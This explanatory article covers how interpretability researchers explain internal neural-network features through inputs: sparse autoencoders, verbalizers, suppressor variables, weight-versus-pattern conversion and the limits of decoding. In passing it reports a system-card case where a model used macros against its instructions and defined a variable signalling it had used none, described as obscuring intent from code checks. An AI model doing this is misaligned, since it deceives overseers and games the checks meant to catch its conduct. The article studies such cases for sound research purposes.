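# When explaining a neural network's internal features by their inputs is faithful, and when it misleads

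## What does it mean to explain an internal feature by its inputs?

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A training procedure sets the weights, and inspecting them does not reveal what the network is doing. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of such networks, therefore often express something internal in terms of inputs, which are images or texts that people can look at and read. An input-space explanation is an input, a part of an input, or a description of inputs, offered as the meaning of some internal quantity.

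Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview contains an example. During training, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training scenario had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this plan, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The card shows the feature beside the transcript, together with the dataset texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic then uses the label to interpret the behavior. It worries that training on such an episode could encourage other failures, because the model would be learning to disregard a limit that it "internally represents as morally wrong".

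That clause rests on several inferences from the displayed texts. The texts show what activates the feature most strongly, the label is a generalization from them, and the clause applies the label to a coding session and attributes a moral judgment to the model. As a precaution, Anthropic's staff used a pipeline that flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, and dropped groups of transcripts in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept. Whether the remaining evidence supports the clause depends on what the clause claims.

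### From an input to a feature

A network processes its input in steps called layers, and each layer works on what the layer before it produced. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion. With x for the input and F₁, F₂ and so on for the layers, it runs

h₀ = x, h₁ = F₁(h₀), h₂ = F₂(h₁), …

until the last layer gives the output. For an image network, x is a list of pixel values. A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation; in a language model there is one such list per layer and token position. A single entry in the list is a unit, or neuron. The whole chain from input to activation is the forward map, and anyone with the weights can compute it exactly.

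A layer's units are only one possible set of axes for its activations, so a unit need not stand for one thing. Suppose a layer with two units has to store how apologetic a text is (3, on some scale) and how technical it is (1). It could keep the values apart, as (3, 1), or store them rotated by 45 degrees. In the rotated version, the first unit holds (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and the second holds (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41, so both units respond to both properties. The rotation loses no information, and adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives back the 3. Such a weighted sum reads the activation along a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rotation to show that a unit's mixed responses can result merely from the choice of coordinates. A feature is a unit or a direction that researchers treat as one variable the network represents.

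Networks can also store more features than they have units, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up traces of other features. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features have directions that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, with value 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the other two.

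Since nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, researchers estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions d from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, and nearly all the z values are zero for any given activation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that sorts news articles by topic. Each activation has 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 6,144 features, at most 8 of which can be nonzero at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A feature fires when its z value is above zero. Training gives each feature an index but no name, so somebody has to name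 it afterwards.

### Five routes back to the input

A neural network maps an input x to a feature's value, f(x). An input-space explanation has to go the other way, from the feature back to inputs.

The most common method is to run the network over a large dataset, sort the inputs by f(x) and look at the top of the list. A person or a language model then labels the feature based on those inputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten documents that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten that do not, and asks for the property that only the activating documents share. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature got its name because it activates on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and other languages, and on a picture of it.

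Another approach is to construct an input instead of taking one from a dataset. Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, starts from something like random noise and changes it step by step to increase f(x). The result approximately maximizes f(x), but it may not resemble anything found in a photograph. The method suits image networks best because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

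A heat map shows which parts of a single input matter to a feature. Each pixel or token gets a score. The simplest score is the derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the feature's value f would change if part xⱼ of the input changed slightly. The same technique also works on the network's final output.

Reconstruction starts from a whole activation, the list h, instead of one feature. It uses a search or a trained network to find an input whose activation is close to h. Many inputs may qualify, which makes this an ill-posed inverse problem, and the choice among them has to depend on something other than the activation.

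The newest method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns a whole activation into words using two language models. A verbalizer writes a text from the activation, and a reconstructor computes an activation from the text. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. In the basic set-up of *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer gets the activation at one token position in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts NLAs, whose code is ordinary English, with SAEs, which learn their own code that people label later.

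A description in words can count as a translation into inputs for a language model, because a language model takes text as input. An image network takes pixels and cannot process the phrase "dog snouts facing left", so for that network the phrase would only be a description of inputs. The NLA reconstructor depends on the description being usable as input. It places the description in a fixed prompt and runs the prompt through a copy of the original model's layers, up to the layer under study. A learned adjustment then converts the resulting activation into an estimate of the original one. So the model can process the description, but the description is not the text that produced the original activation.

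This matters because the descriptions often sound like reports of thoughts. In another Mythos Preview episode, the model used macros against its instructions, then defined an unused variable indicating that it had used no macros. Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a model trained to summarize activations in words, described the activation at that point as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The verbalizer generated this apparent confession from another model's activations, and Anthropic cautions that verbalizers can invent details.

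### Encoding and decoding models

Neuroscientists have two names for the two directions of travel. An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus, and a decoding model predicts the stimulus, or a label for it, from neural activity. In the linear case, with stimulus properties s and measured responses r, the two look deceptively alike:

encoding: rᵢ ≈ b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …  decoding: sⱼ ≈ w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

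Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, stress that an encoding model goes from stimuli to activity, as a sensory system does, so it can serve as a hypothesis about how the brain produces that activity. A decoder that recovers the stimulus from activity reverses this process. It can show that information is present, but it is not a model of what the brain computes. The exception is a decoder that predicts the subject's behavior, because the brain also turns activity into behavior.

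Machine learning uses both encoding and decoding models. A probe is a decoding model: a classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation. A feature's label can work as an encoding model, because if "guilt and shame" is the right description, it should predict which new texts make the feature fire. Reconstruction and verbalization both work backward from activation to input.

Neuroscientists met these difficulties first because for decades they had recordings of activity without knowing the function that produced them, so they had to infer function from response. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers around 1970 offered cells that responded to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects, and how later work studied what information whole populations of cells carry and what other regions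 read out from them. It argues that research on artificial vision networks has since followed a very similar path. Neuroscientists also found that a decoder can put a large weight on a measurement that carries no signal and only cancels noise (a suppressor variable), and that inferring a mental process from an active brain region (reverse inference) is risky when other processes activate the region too.

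The parallel has limits. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that both fields have to relate distributed internal activity to behavior, but that an artificial network is far easier to experiment on. An experimenter can record its activations exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same input. This removes measurement noise, but the experimenter still has to work out what the recorded activations mean.

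### Four claims about a feature

People who say a feature "is about" guilt may be making any of four claims, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is a response claim: inputs that involve guilt excite the feature. Nothing follows about what else excites it.

An information claim is that, over a stated population of inputs, the feature's value helps an observer tell whether guilt is present. Unlike a response claim, it also depends on how the feature behaves on passages that aren't about guilt. If the feature fires on 90% of passages about guilt and on 90% of all other passages, the response claim is true. But seeing the feature fire doesn't change the odds that a passage is about guilt, so the information claim is false, at least for an observer who sees only whether the feature fires.

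A use claim is about what the rest of the network does with a feature. Suppose two units, A and B, both rise by 1 whenever a text contains an apology, and the output is 2A + 0B. An observer can detect the apology equally well from either unit, but the network uses only A. Researchers find such differences by intervention. They overwrite the feature with another value, leave the other computations in place and see whether the output changes. The output has to change in a way that fits the information the feature supposedly carries, because a large change to the activations in almost any direction may disturb a network. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) states that a feature's selectivity for a concept is evidence of co-occurrence, not of causal use.

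The strongest is a mechanistic claim, which assigns the feature a stated role in producing the behavior. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal role from causal relevance. If changing the "guilt" feature changed what Mythos Preview did with the files, the feature would be causally relevant, but several roles would remain possible. It might represent that the planned action is wrong, in which case lowering it should affect the choice of action. Or it might only prepare apologetic wording for the final message, in which case lowering it should mainly affect the wording. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer six-level scale and reserve the top level for accounts that predict the results of changes they were not fitted to. They also warn that their levels are not a strict chain of implication, and the same is true of these four claims. For example, a feature can carry information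 about guilt by being inactive when guilt appears.

The word "represents" hides these distinctions. At the lowest of Shi and colleagues' levels, a feature is represented if some decoder can predict it better with the activation than without it. That is an information claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to later stages, which is at least a use claim. Anthropic's phrase "internally represents as morally wrong" can be read either way, and the feature's strongest examples do not show that later layers use the information. Each of the five routes back to the input can be judged by the strongest of the four claims it can support.

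### Faithfulness and null controls

Readers tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility and separates it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation at all.

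A network's processing has many properties, and an explanation can be faithful to one but not another. For example, a label may correctly describe when a feature fires but misdescribe what the network does with it. There is also no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers assess it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

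Almost every method can be checked with a null control, which takes little effort: researchers run the same procedure where there is nothing to find and see whether the result still looks convincing. If a heat-map method gave equally crisp maps for a network with random weights, the crispness would be no evidence about what the trained network had learned. The control has to resemble the real case closely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing on features with sinister labels could make language models give harmful answers. For comparison, they also pushed on 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of 200 that had shifted most in training. In its experiments on whether Mythos Preview recognizes tests, Anthropic built control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to the question,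 such as one about a train arriving at the station and one about it leaving.

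## Do the weights that detect a signal show what the signal looks like?

The simplest unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Anyone with the network can read the weights, but they can give a wrong picture of the signal even when the unit detects it perfectly. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing for neuroscientists, who often trained a model to decode brain recordings and then assumed that the areas with large weights were involved in the decoded process. In the paper's extreme case, a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut may remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed to be removed.

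### A detector that gives weight to noise

Suppose two sensors record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d  x₂ = d

Suppose s and d are independent with mean zero, and the signal has variance 1 and the disturbance variance 4. Only a fifth of the variance of x₁ then comes from the signal, so the best linear estimate of s from x₁ alone leaves 80% of the signal's variance unexplained. x₂ alone gives no information about s. But x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best detector has weights (1, −1). Here x₂ is a pure suppressor variable, whose weight only cancels the heartbeat in x₁. Someone who took the size of a weight as a sign of signal would wrongly conclude that the two sensors pick up the signal equally strongly.

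The remedy is to ask how each sensor varies with the detector's output, which we can write as ŝ = x₁ − x₂:

Cov(x₁, ŝ) = Cov(s + d, s) = 1
Cov(x₂, ŝ) = Cov(d, s) = 0

Haufe and colleagues call the result, (1, 0), the activation pattern, which shows where in the data the signal appears. They call the weights (1, −1), which recover the signal from the data, the extraction filter.

A sensor without signal can even get the largest weight. In another of the paper's examples, two experimental conditions differ in their average on sensor x₁ but not on sensor x₂, and the noise in the two sensors is correlated. Alone, x₁ correlates with the condition at 0.83 and x₂ at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

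### Converting weights into patterns

For any number of inputs and detectors, the conversion is

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

Each column of W holds one detector's weights, and the matching column of A holds that detector's pattern. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the detectors' outputs. With a single detector, Σₛ is the variance of its output, so each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one input with the output, divided by that variance. In the example, Σₓ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0).

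The formula holds for every linear detector, good or bad, as long as no detector's output is a linear combination of the others'. It gives the only matrix A for which the inputs equal A times the outputs plus a remainder uncorrelated with those outputs. A therefore correctly describes the detector's output, which may or may not be the signal. It matches the signal's own pattern only if the signal enters the inputs linearly, the rest of the input is uncorrelated with the signal, and the detector extracts the signal well.

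The last condition is easy to violate. A detector with weights (1, 0) just passes on x₁. Its output is s + d, with variance 5, and its covariances with the two sensors are 5 and 4. The pattern is therefore (1, 0.8), so this time it is the pattern that marks the sensor without signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a detector decodes the signal before interpreting its pattern. It also follows that forcing most weights to zero, a common way to make models look simpler, does not make the weights more trustworthy.

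The second condition fails if, for example, the subject's heart beats harder whenever the signal is strong. Then x₂ is associated with the signal and will appear in the pattern. Covariance can't show whether the sensor picks up the process under study or something that merely accompanies it.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the weights differ from the signal's pattern only in scale. If the inputs are uncorrelated but have different variances, the weights and the pattern are still zero for the same inputs. Neuroimaging data hardly ever satisfy either condition.

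Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings from 64 sensors, with 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% other noise, and trained three versions of a linear classifier. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the patterns converted from those weights correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. All three classifiers put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained only disturbance. These weights recurred across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test.

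The paper also checks this on real data, since simulations contain whatever their designers put in. Physics predicts how electrical activity from one small spot in the brain spreads through the head. The team extracted five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a person resting with eyes closed. A single source in the brain could account almost perfectly for each converted pattern, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. For the weights, the best single source reached correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

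Converting weights to a pattern is less useful for an ordinary least-squares detector of a known target, because the pattern is then proportional to each input's covariance with the target, which can be computed without training a detector. The conversion is more useful for explaining the detector's output itself, such as the output of a unit that emerged inside a network and that nobody has labeled.

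### The input that excites a linear unit most

Instead of reading the weights, a researcher might search for the unit's favorite input. For a linear unit this leads straight back to the weights. The output for an input x is

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers and θ is the angle between them. If the length of x is fixed, only the angle can change, and the output is largest when the angle is zero. The optimal input is therefore a scaled copy of the weights.

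In the two-sensor example, the optimal input of length 1 is (0.71, −0.71), which produces an output of 1.41. In real recordings with that output, s is 1.41 and d averages zero, so the average input is (1.41, 0). The second sensor therefore averages zero in these recordings, although the optimal input seems to show a detector for a negative reading there. Averaging the inputs that produce a given output shows the pattern, while the optimal input shows the filter.

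The same thing could happen in an image. Suppose a unit detects whether a small lamp is on in photographs whose overall brightness varies. It can cancel out the overall brightness by giving the lamp's pixels positive weights and the surrounding pixels negative ones. Its preferred image will then show a bright dot in a dark ring, even if the brightness of the surroundings is unrelated to whether the lamp is on. The ring reflects how the unit computes, but it would mislead anyone who took it for part of what the unit detects. Activation maximization in a deep network follows gradients, which act like these weights because the network is approximately linear over a small enough step.

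### Patterns inside a network

This argument applies to artificial neural networks as well as brains. Suppose the two sensors are two units in a layer, and the detector is a probe for guilt. Guilt moves the activation along (1, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). So the probe's weight on the second unit is not evidence that the unit has anything to do with guilt.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) made this point about the visualization methods of the time in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, observing that the direction of the weights depends largely on the disturbance. If the heartbeat reached the second sensor at double strength, so that x₂ = 2d, the best weights would change to (1, −½), although the signal had not changed. If instead the signal leaked into the second sensor at half strength, so that x₂ = d + s/2, the best weights would become (2, −2), which has the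 same direction as the original weights. Several popular methods, including DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, reduce to the weights when the network is a single linear unit, so they too would show the filter.

The paper proposed two replacements. Ordinary gradient methods work backward from the output to the input, multiplying by each neuron's weights along the way. One of the replacements, PatternNet, does the same but uses each neuron's pattern instead of its weights. It estimates the patterns from data with a version of the covariance formula. Neurons in these networks usually pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so they need to cancel disturbances only when their output is positive. PatternNet therefore estimates a separate pattern from cases where the output is positive.

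PatternAttribution instead multiplies the weight and pattern entry by entry to show how much each part of the input contributes. For a recording with s = 1 and d = 2, the sensors read (3, 2) and PatternAttribution gives (1, 0). An older rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), multiplies each weight by its input and gives (3, −2). These numbers add up to the correct output of 1, but they include +2 and −2 from the heartbeat, which cancel in the network's output but still appear in the heat map.

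Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear model could predict the neuron's output from what remained. A good estimate should leave little to predict. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. The comparison somewhat favors the patterns because the method fits them to this same criterion, though on other images. Still, it shows that the weights of a real network can differ greatly from the directions in which its neurons' inputs vary with their outputs.

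A second test covered each photograph patch by patch, starting with the patches that a heat map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. It fell fastest with the heat maps that used separate patterns for positive outputs. The plain linear conversion did poorly, so the formula that is exact for one linear unit does not carry over unchanged to a deep network.

### Tests with known suppressors

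In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built images for which they knew which pixels a correct explanation (XAI stands for explainable AI) should mark. Nobody knows this for photographs. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and belongs to one of two classes. The class changes the brightness of two blobs, at the upper left and the lower left. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, changes blobs at the upper left and the upper right. The upper right corner is thus a suppressor, which a classifier can use to correct for the disturbance at the upper left. Correlated noise covers the whole image.

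The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and applied more than a dozen explanation methods. They scored each method by how well its importance values separated class-related pixels from the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The weakest setting was a null control with no signal, and every method scored at chance there.

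At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but the explanations differed widely. Scores leveled off near 0.6 for LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, and for two methods that shuffle one pixel's values across images and measure how much worse the classifier does. SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory, and LRP did moderately well. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. The shuffling methods and LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only disturbance, than to the lower left, which contains only signal.

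These scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the class. In this linear setting, the pattern directly estimates that association, so its best score shows that it measures what it was designed to measure. PatternNet's and PatternAttribution's maps for a single image also closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. Because the class-related pixels are the same in every image of the benchmark, a method can score well by reproducing the statistics of the dataset, which would be little help in explaining one particular decision.

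Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) confirmed the main result algebraically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, deriving formulas for what each method returns on a two-input problem with one suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a reference input), LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor some importance. The pattern gives it exactly zero, as do several other methods that account for correlations between inputs.

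The same paper found that common tests of faithfulness also rate the suppressor as important. These tests remove an input and measure how much worse the model gets. In the two-sensor example, removing x₂ leaves an output of s + d, with an error variance of 4. Removing x₁ leaves −d, with an error variance of 5. By this test, x₂ is nearly as important as x₁ even though it contains no signal, and a heat map that ignored x₂ would look unfaithful.

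How often this happens in practice is unclear. Wilming and colleagues write that the effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications, and they recommend simulations with realistic data for each one.

### Non-linear models

In a non-linear model, a feature's role can change from one example to the next, so a single covariance for the whole dataset is too crude. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, which applies the conversion around one example at a time. It first approximates the model near that example with a linear one, using LIME or a similar method, to get local weights. It then computes how each feature varies with the linear approximation's output across the training data, counting nearby examples more heavily.

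Their illustration has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so an ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 1, the gradient is (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x₃ gets a weight equal in magnitude to that of x₂. The covariance of x₃ with the local output is the variance of d times (2 − 1 − 1), which is zero, and the converted explanation is proportional to (2, 1, 0).

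That exact zero assumes that the inputs near the chosen point vary together as they do in the whole dataset. In a small round neighborhood they don't, because they vary about equally in every direction, so the pattern moves back toward the weights. In the two-sensor example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian and a Gaussian curve determines how much each neighbor counts. For every 1 the conversion gives x₁, it gives x₂ −0.04 when the curve has variance 100 and −0.8 when the variance is 1. Making the explanation more local therefore leaves more of the suppressor in it.

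Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial 64 × 64 pixel images in which the class depends on Tetris-like shapes against a noisy background. It clearly beat the other methods in most of the non-linear settings. In the exception, where the shapes move and rotate against correlated noise, PatternLocal still beat the other explanation methods, but two simple edge detectors, which do not use the model at all, did as well or better.

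The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are weaker. One score measures how far the importance in a heat map would have to move to land on the true lesions, so lower is better. Over the whole image, PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than integrated gradients at 0.101 and an edge detector at 0.131. When the comparison included only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best at 0.102, followed by 0.158 for the next method. With this restriction, about 83% of PatternLocal's importance still lay outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied enormously between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong given these results.

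The method also needs representative training data near each input, and the images must be aligned so that the same position means roughly the same thing in each one. That is a reasonable assumption for brain scans but a doubtful one for ordinary photographs. The researchers tuned the neighborhood size and other settings by comparing explanations with the correct answers on a validation set, and such answers aren't available outside a benchmark. They tuned the rival methods the same way where those had settings to tune.

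### Is credit for a suppressor an error?

All these tests count importance given to a suppressor as a mistake. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend that view by proposing that a method should give an input importance only if the input is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people may otherwise draw false conclusions from explanations. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women although the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk or that the model is unreliable.

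The opposing view is that the model does use the suppressor, so a method that hides this is unfaithful to the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, made a similar idea an axiom. If two inputs differ in one entry and the model gives them different outputs, that entry must receive some credit. The two-sensor detector turns (3, 2) into 1 and (3, 0) into 3, so x₂ must receive credit under this axiom. A developer who deleted x₂ because its pattern is zero would ruin the detector.

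Haufe and colleagues answer that in examples like this one the output does not depend on the suppressor at all, and they question what it means for a model to "use" an input. If the heart beats harder and d rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and the output does not change. But overwriting x₂ alone with a value 1 higher lowers the output by 1. The first intervention changes the source of the disturbance, which affects both sensors. The second changes a single number after the measurement, which produces combinations of readings that may never occur in ordinary use.

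So the two sides are answering different questions: which inputs carry information about the target, and which inputs the function operates on. The input x₂ carries no information about the target, but the function does operate on it. In the terms used earlier for features, crediting x₂ is therefore right as a use claim and wrong as an information claim about s. The 2026 paper comes close to saying this when it grants that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call an input "important" on the basis of a heat map alone, without stating which question the map answers.

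The weights and the pattern give different information, because the pattern depends on the data as well as on the network. If the weights stay at (1, −1) but the two inputs are independent with variance 1, the pattern becomes (½, −½). The output now partly tracks x₂, although the detector is unchanged. For the same reason, a large weight on a protected attribute, such as gender in a hiring model, reveals little about how the model uses that attribute. The model may be treating gender as evidence about future performance, or it may be removing the effect of gender from some other measurement, and the weights can be identical in the two cases.

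## If information can be decoded from an activation, does the model use it?

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the idea that if a classifier can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. By "represents" they mean that the pattern plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. The dictum therefore treats successful decoding as strong evidence that the system uses the information. They find this inference in many neuroscience papers and argue that the dictum is false.

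### The decoder's dictum

The dictum has a reasonable motivation. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, later areas must be able to extract it. To a first approximation, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so a linear classifier looks like a stand-in for the brain's own decoding. Neuroscientists who reason this way avoid powerful non-linear classifiers, which might extract information that no neuron could.

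Ritchie and colleagues reply that the classifier's weighted sum need not be one that the brain computes. A classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whatever its origin. For example, most cells in V5/MT+, a visual area that specializes in motion, respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet one brain-scanning study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely reason is a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which has little to do with how its cells encode motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not recover this from scans of the same areas.

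Some of these mismatches arise because scans are coarse. But even a network's exact activations don't show whether the network computes anything like the classifier's weighted sum.

Linking decoding to behavior helps somewhat in showing that the brain uses the information. In one experiment, people told shapes apart, and a classifier could decode the shape category from two visual regions. For only one of these regions, decoding worked when people answered correctly but failed when they made mistakes, which suggests that their answers depended on that region. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this insufficient, because a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They prefer to test whether a psychological model can predict behavior in detail from the activity. For example, people should respond faster to stimuli that evoke activity further from the classifier's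 boundary, and two studies found that they do.

### Decoding one code from another

Decoding can succeed even if the researcher is wrong about how the information is encoded. A simulation demonstrates this with the numbers from 0 to 99,999. Each number's 17 binary digits represent brain activity at 17 locations, but the imaginary researcher believes that the brain uses decimal digits, so that 3,497 has the features 0, 3, 4, 9 and 7.

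A linear encoding model learns to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones, using 90% of the numbers. For each remaining number, the simulation ranks all the test numbers by how closely their actual activity matches the predicted activity. On average, the correct number ranks above about 70% of the candidates, compared with 50% by chance. The decimal model therefore partly decodes numbers it was not trained on, although the simulated brain contains no decimal digits.

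Decoding binary digits from decimal ones works because the two schemes are systematically related. The leftmost binary digit stands for 65,536. It is 0 for every number whose first decimal digit is 5 or less and 1 for every number whose first decimal digit is 7 or more, so a linear model can predict it quite well. If each number had a random binary code instead, nothing the model learned from some numbers would carry over to others, and decoding would fail. Successful decoding therefore rules out an arbitrary relation between the two schemes, but it can't show that they are the same.

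A score of 70% also leaves a lot unexplained. A model with the correct binary features would identify every number, so it helps to test rival schemes and see how close the best one comes to a perfect score. In a language model, a probe for guilt might likewise succeed because a layer represents apologies and angry replies, even if nothing in the layer corresponds to guilt itself.

### What encoding and decoding models reveal about causes

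A decoder that recovers the stimulus from brain activity runs in the wrong direction to be a model of how the brain processes that stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that if the brain's goal were to recover the image from its own activity, it could have kept a copy. Instead, the brain passes information on to guide action. A probe that recovers the input text from a language model's activations also runs backward, because the model's later layers help predict the next token.

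They also point out that decoding a stimulus requires only a difference in activity. A photograph of a cat and one of a dog produce different activity in the retina, so a classifier can distinguish them from that activity, although the retina does not sort animals into species. Testing the classifier on photographs of other cats and dogs gives better evidence that the activity separates the two categories. Even then, the feature that distinguishes them might be the shape of the ears or eyes.

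In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions each type of model allows. Suppose an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random and takes several measurements of brain activity. A measurement is relevant for encoding if it varies with the stimulus. It is relevant for decoding if removing it, but keeping all the others, makes the best possible decoder worse.

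The encoding result has a clear meaning. Because the experimenter sets the stimulus at random, any measurement that varies with it must be an effect of it. The decoding result alone is inconclusive either way. Suppose the stimulus S affects X₁, which in turn affects X₂:

S → X₁ → X₂

X₂ is an effect of the stimulus, but it adds no information about the stimulus to a decoder that already has X₁, so the decoder can drop it. The opposite error occurs if S → X₁ ← X₂, where X₂ is not an effect of the stimulus but the decoder needs it to correct X₁, just as the earlier detector needed the heartbeat sensor.

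Using both models on the same data allows further conclusions:

| Varies with the stimulus? | Needed for decoding? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect, by way of other measurements |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps the decoder correct for other influences |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor helpful context |

These rules assume that there is enough data to detect every dependence and that no influences happen to cancel exactly. Weichwald and colleagues applied them to scalp recordings from 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. They concluded that the instruction affected rhythms in some higher brain areas, including the precuneus, only through other brain processes.

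Whether the brain uses a measured signal depends on whether the signal affects behavior, and the rules for inferring that are weaker. An experimenter can randomize the stimulus but not the response. A signal that predicts the response may just share a hidden cause with it, and combining the two models does not resolve this. The models can only rule out a signal as a cause of the response when the two are unrelated. In an artificial network, researchers can go further by changing the activation itself.

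### Probes for grammar

Probing came to machine learning from neuroscience (*Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021), and the same doubts soon followed. One was whether a probe finds information in the activations or learns the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model. The probes had to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorizing the labels.

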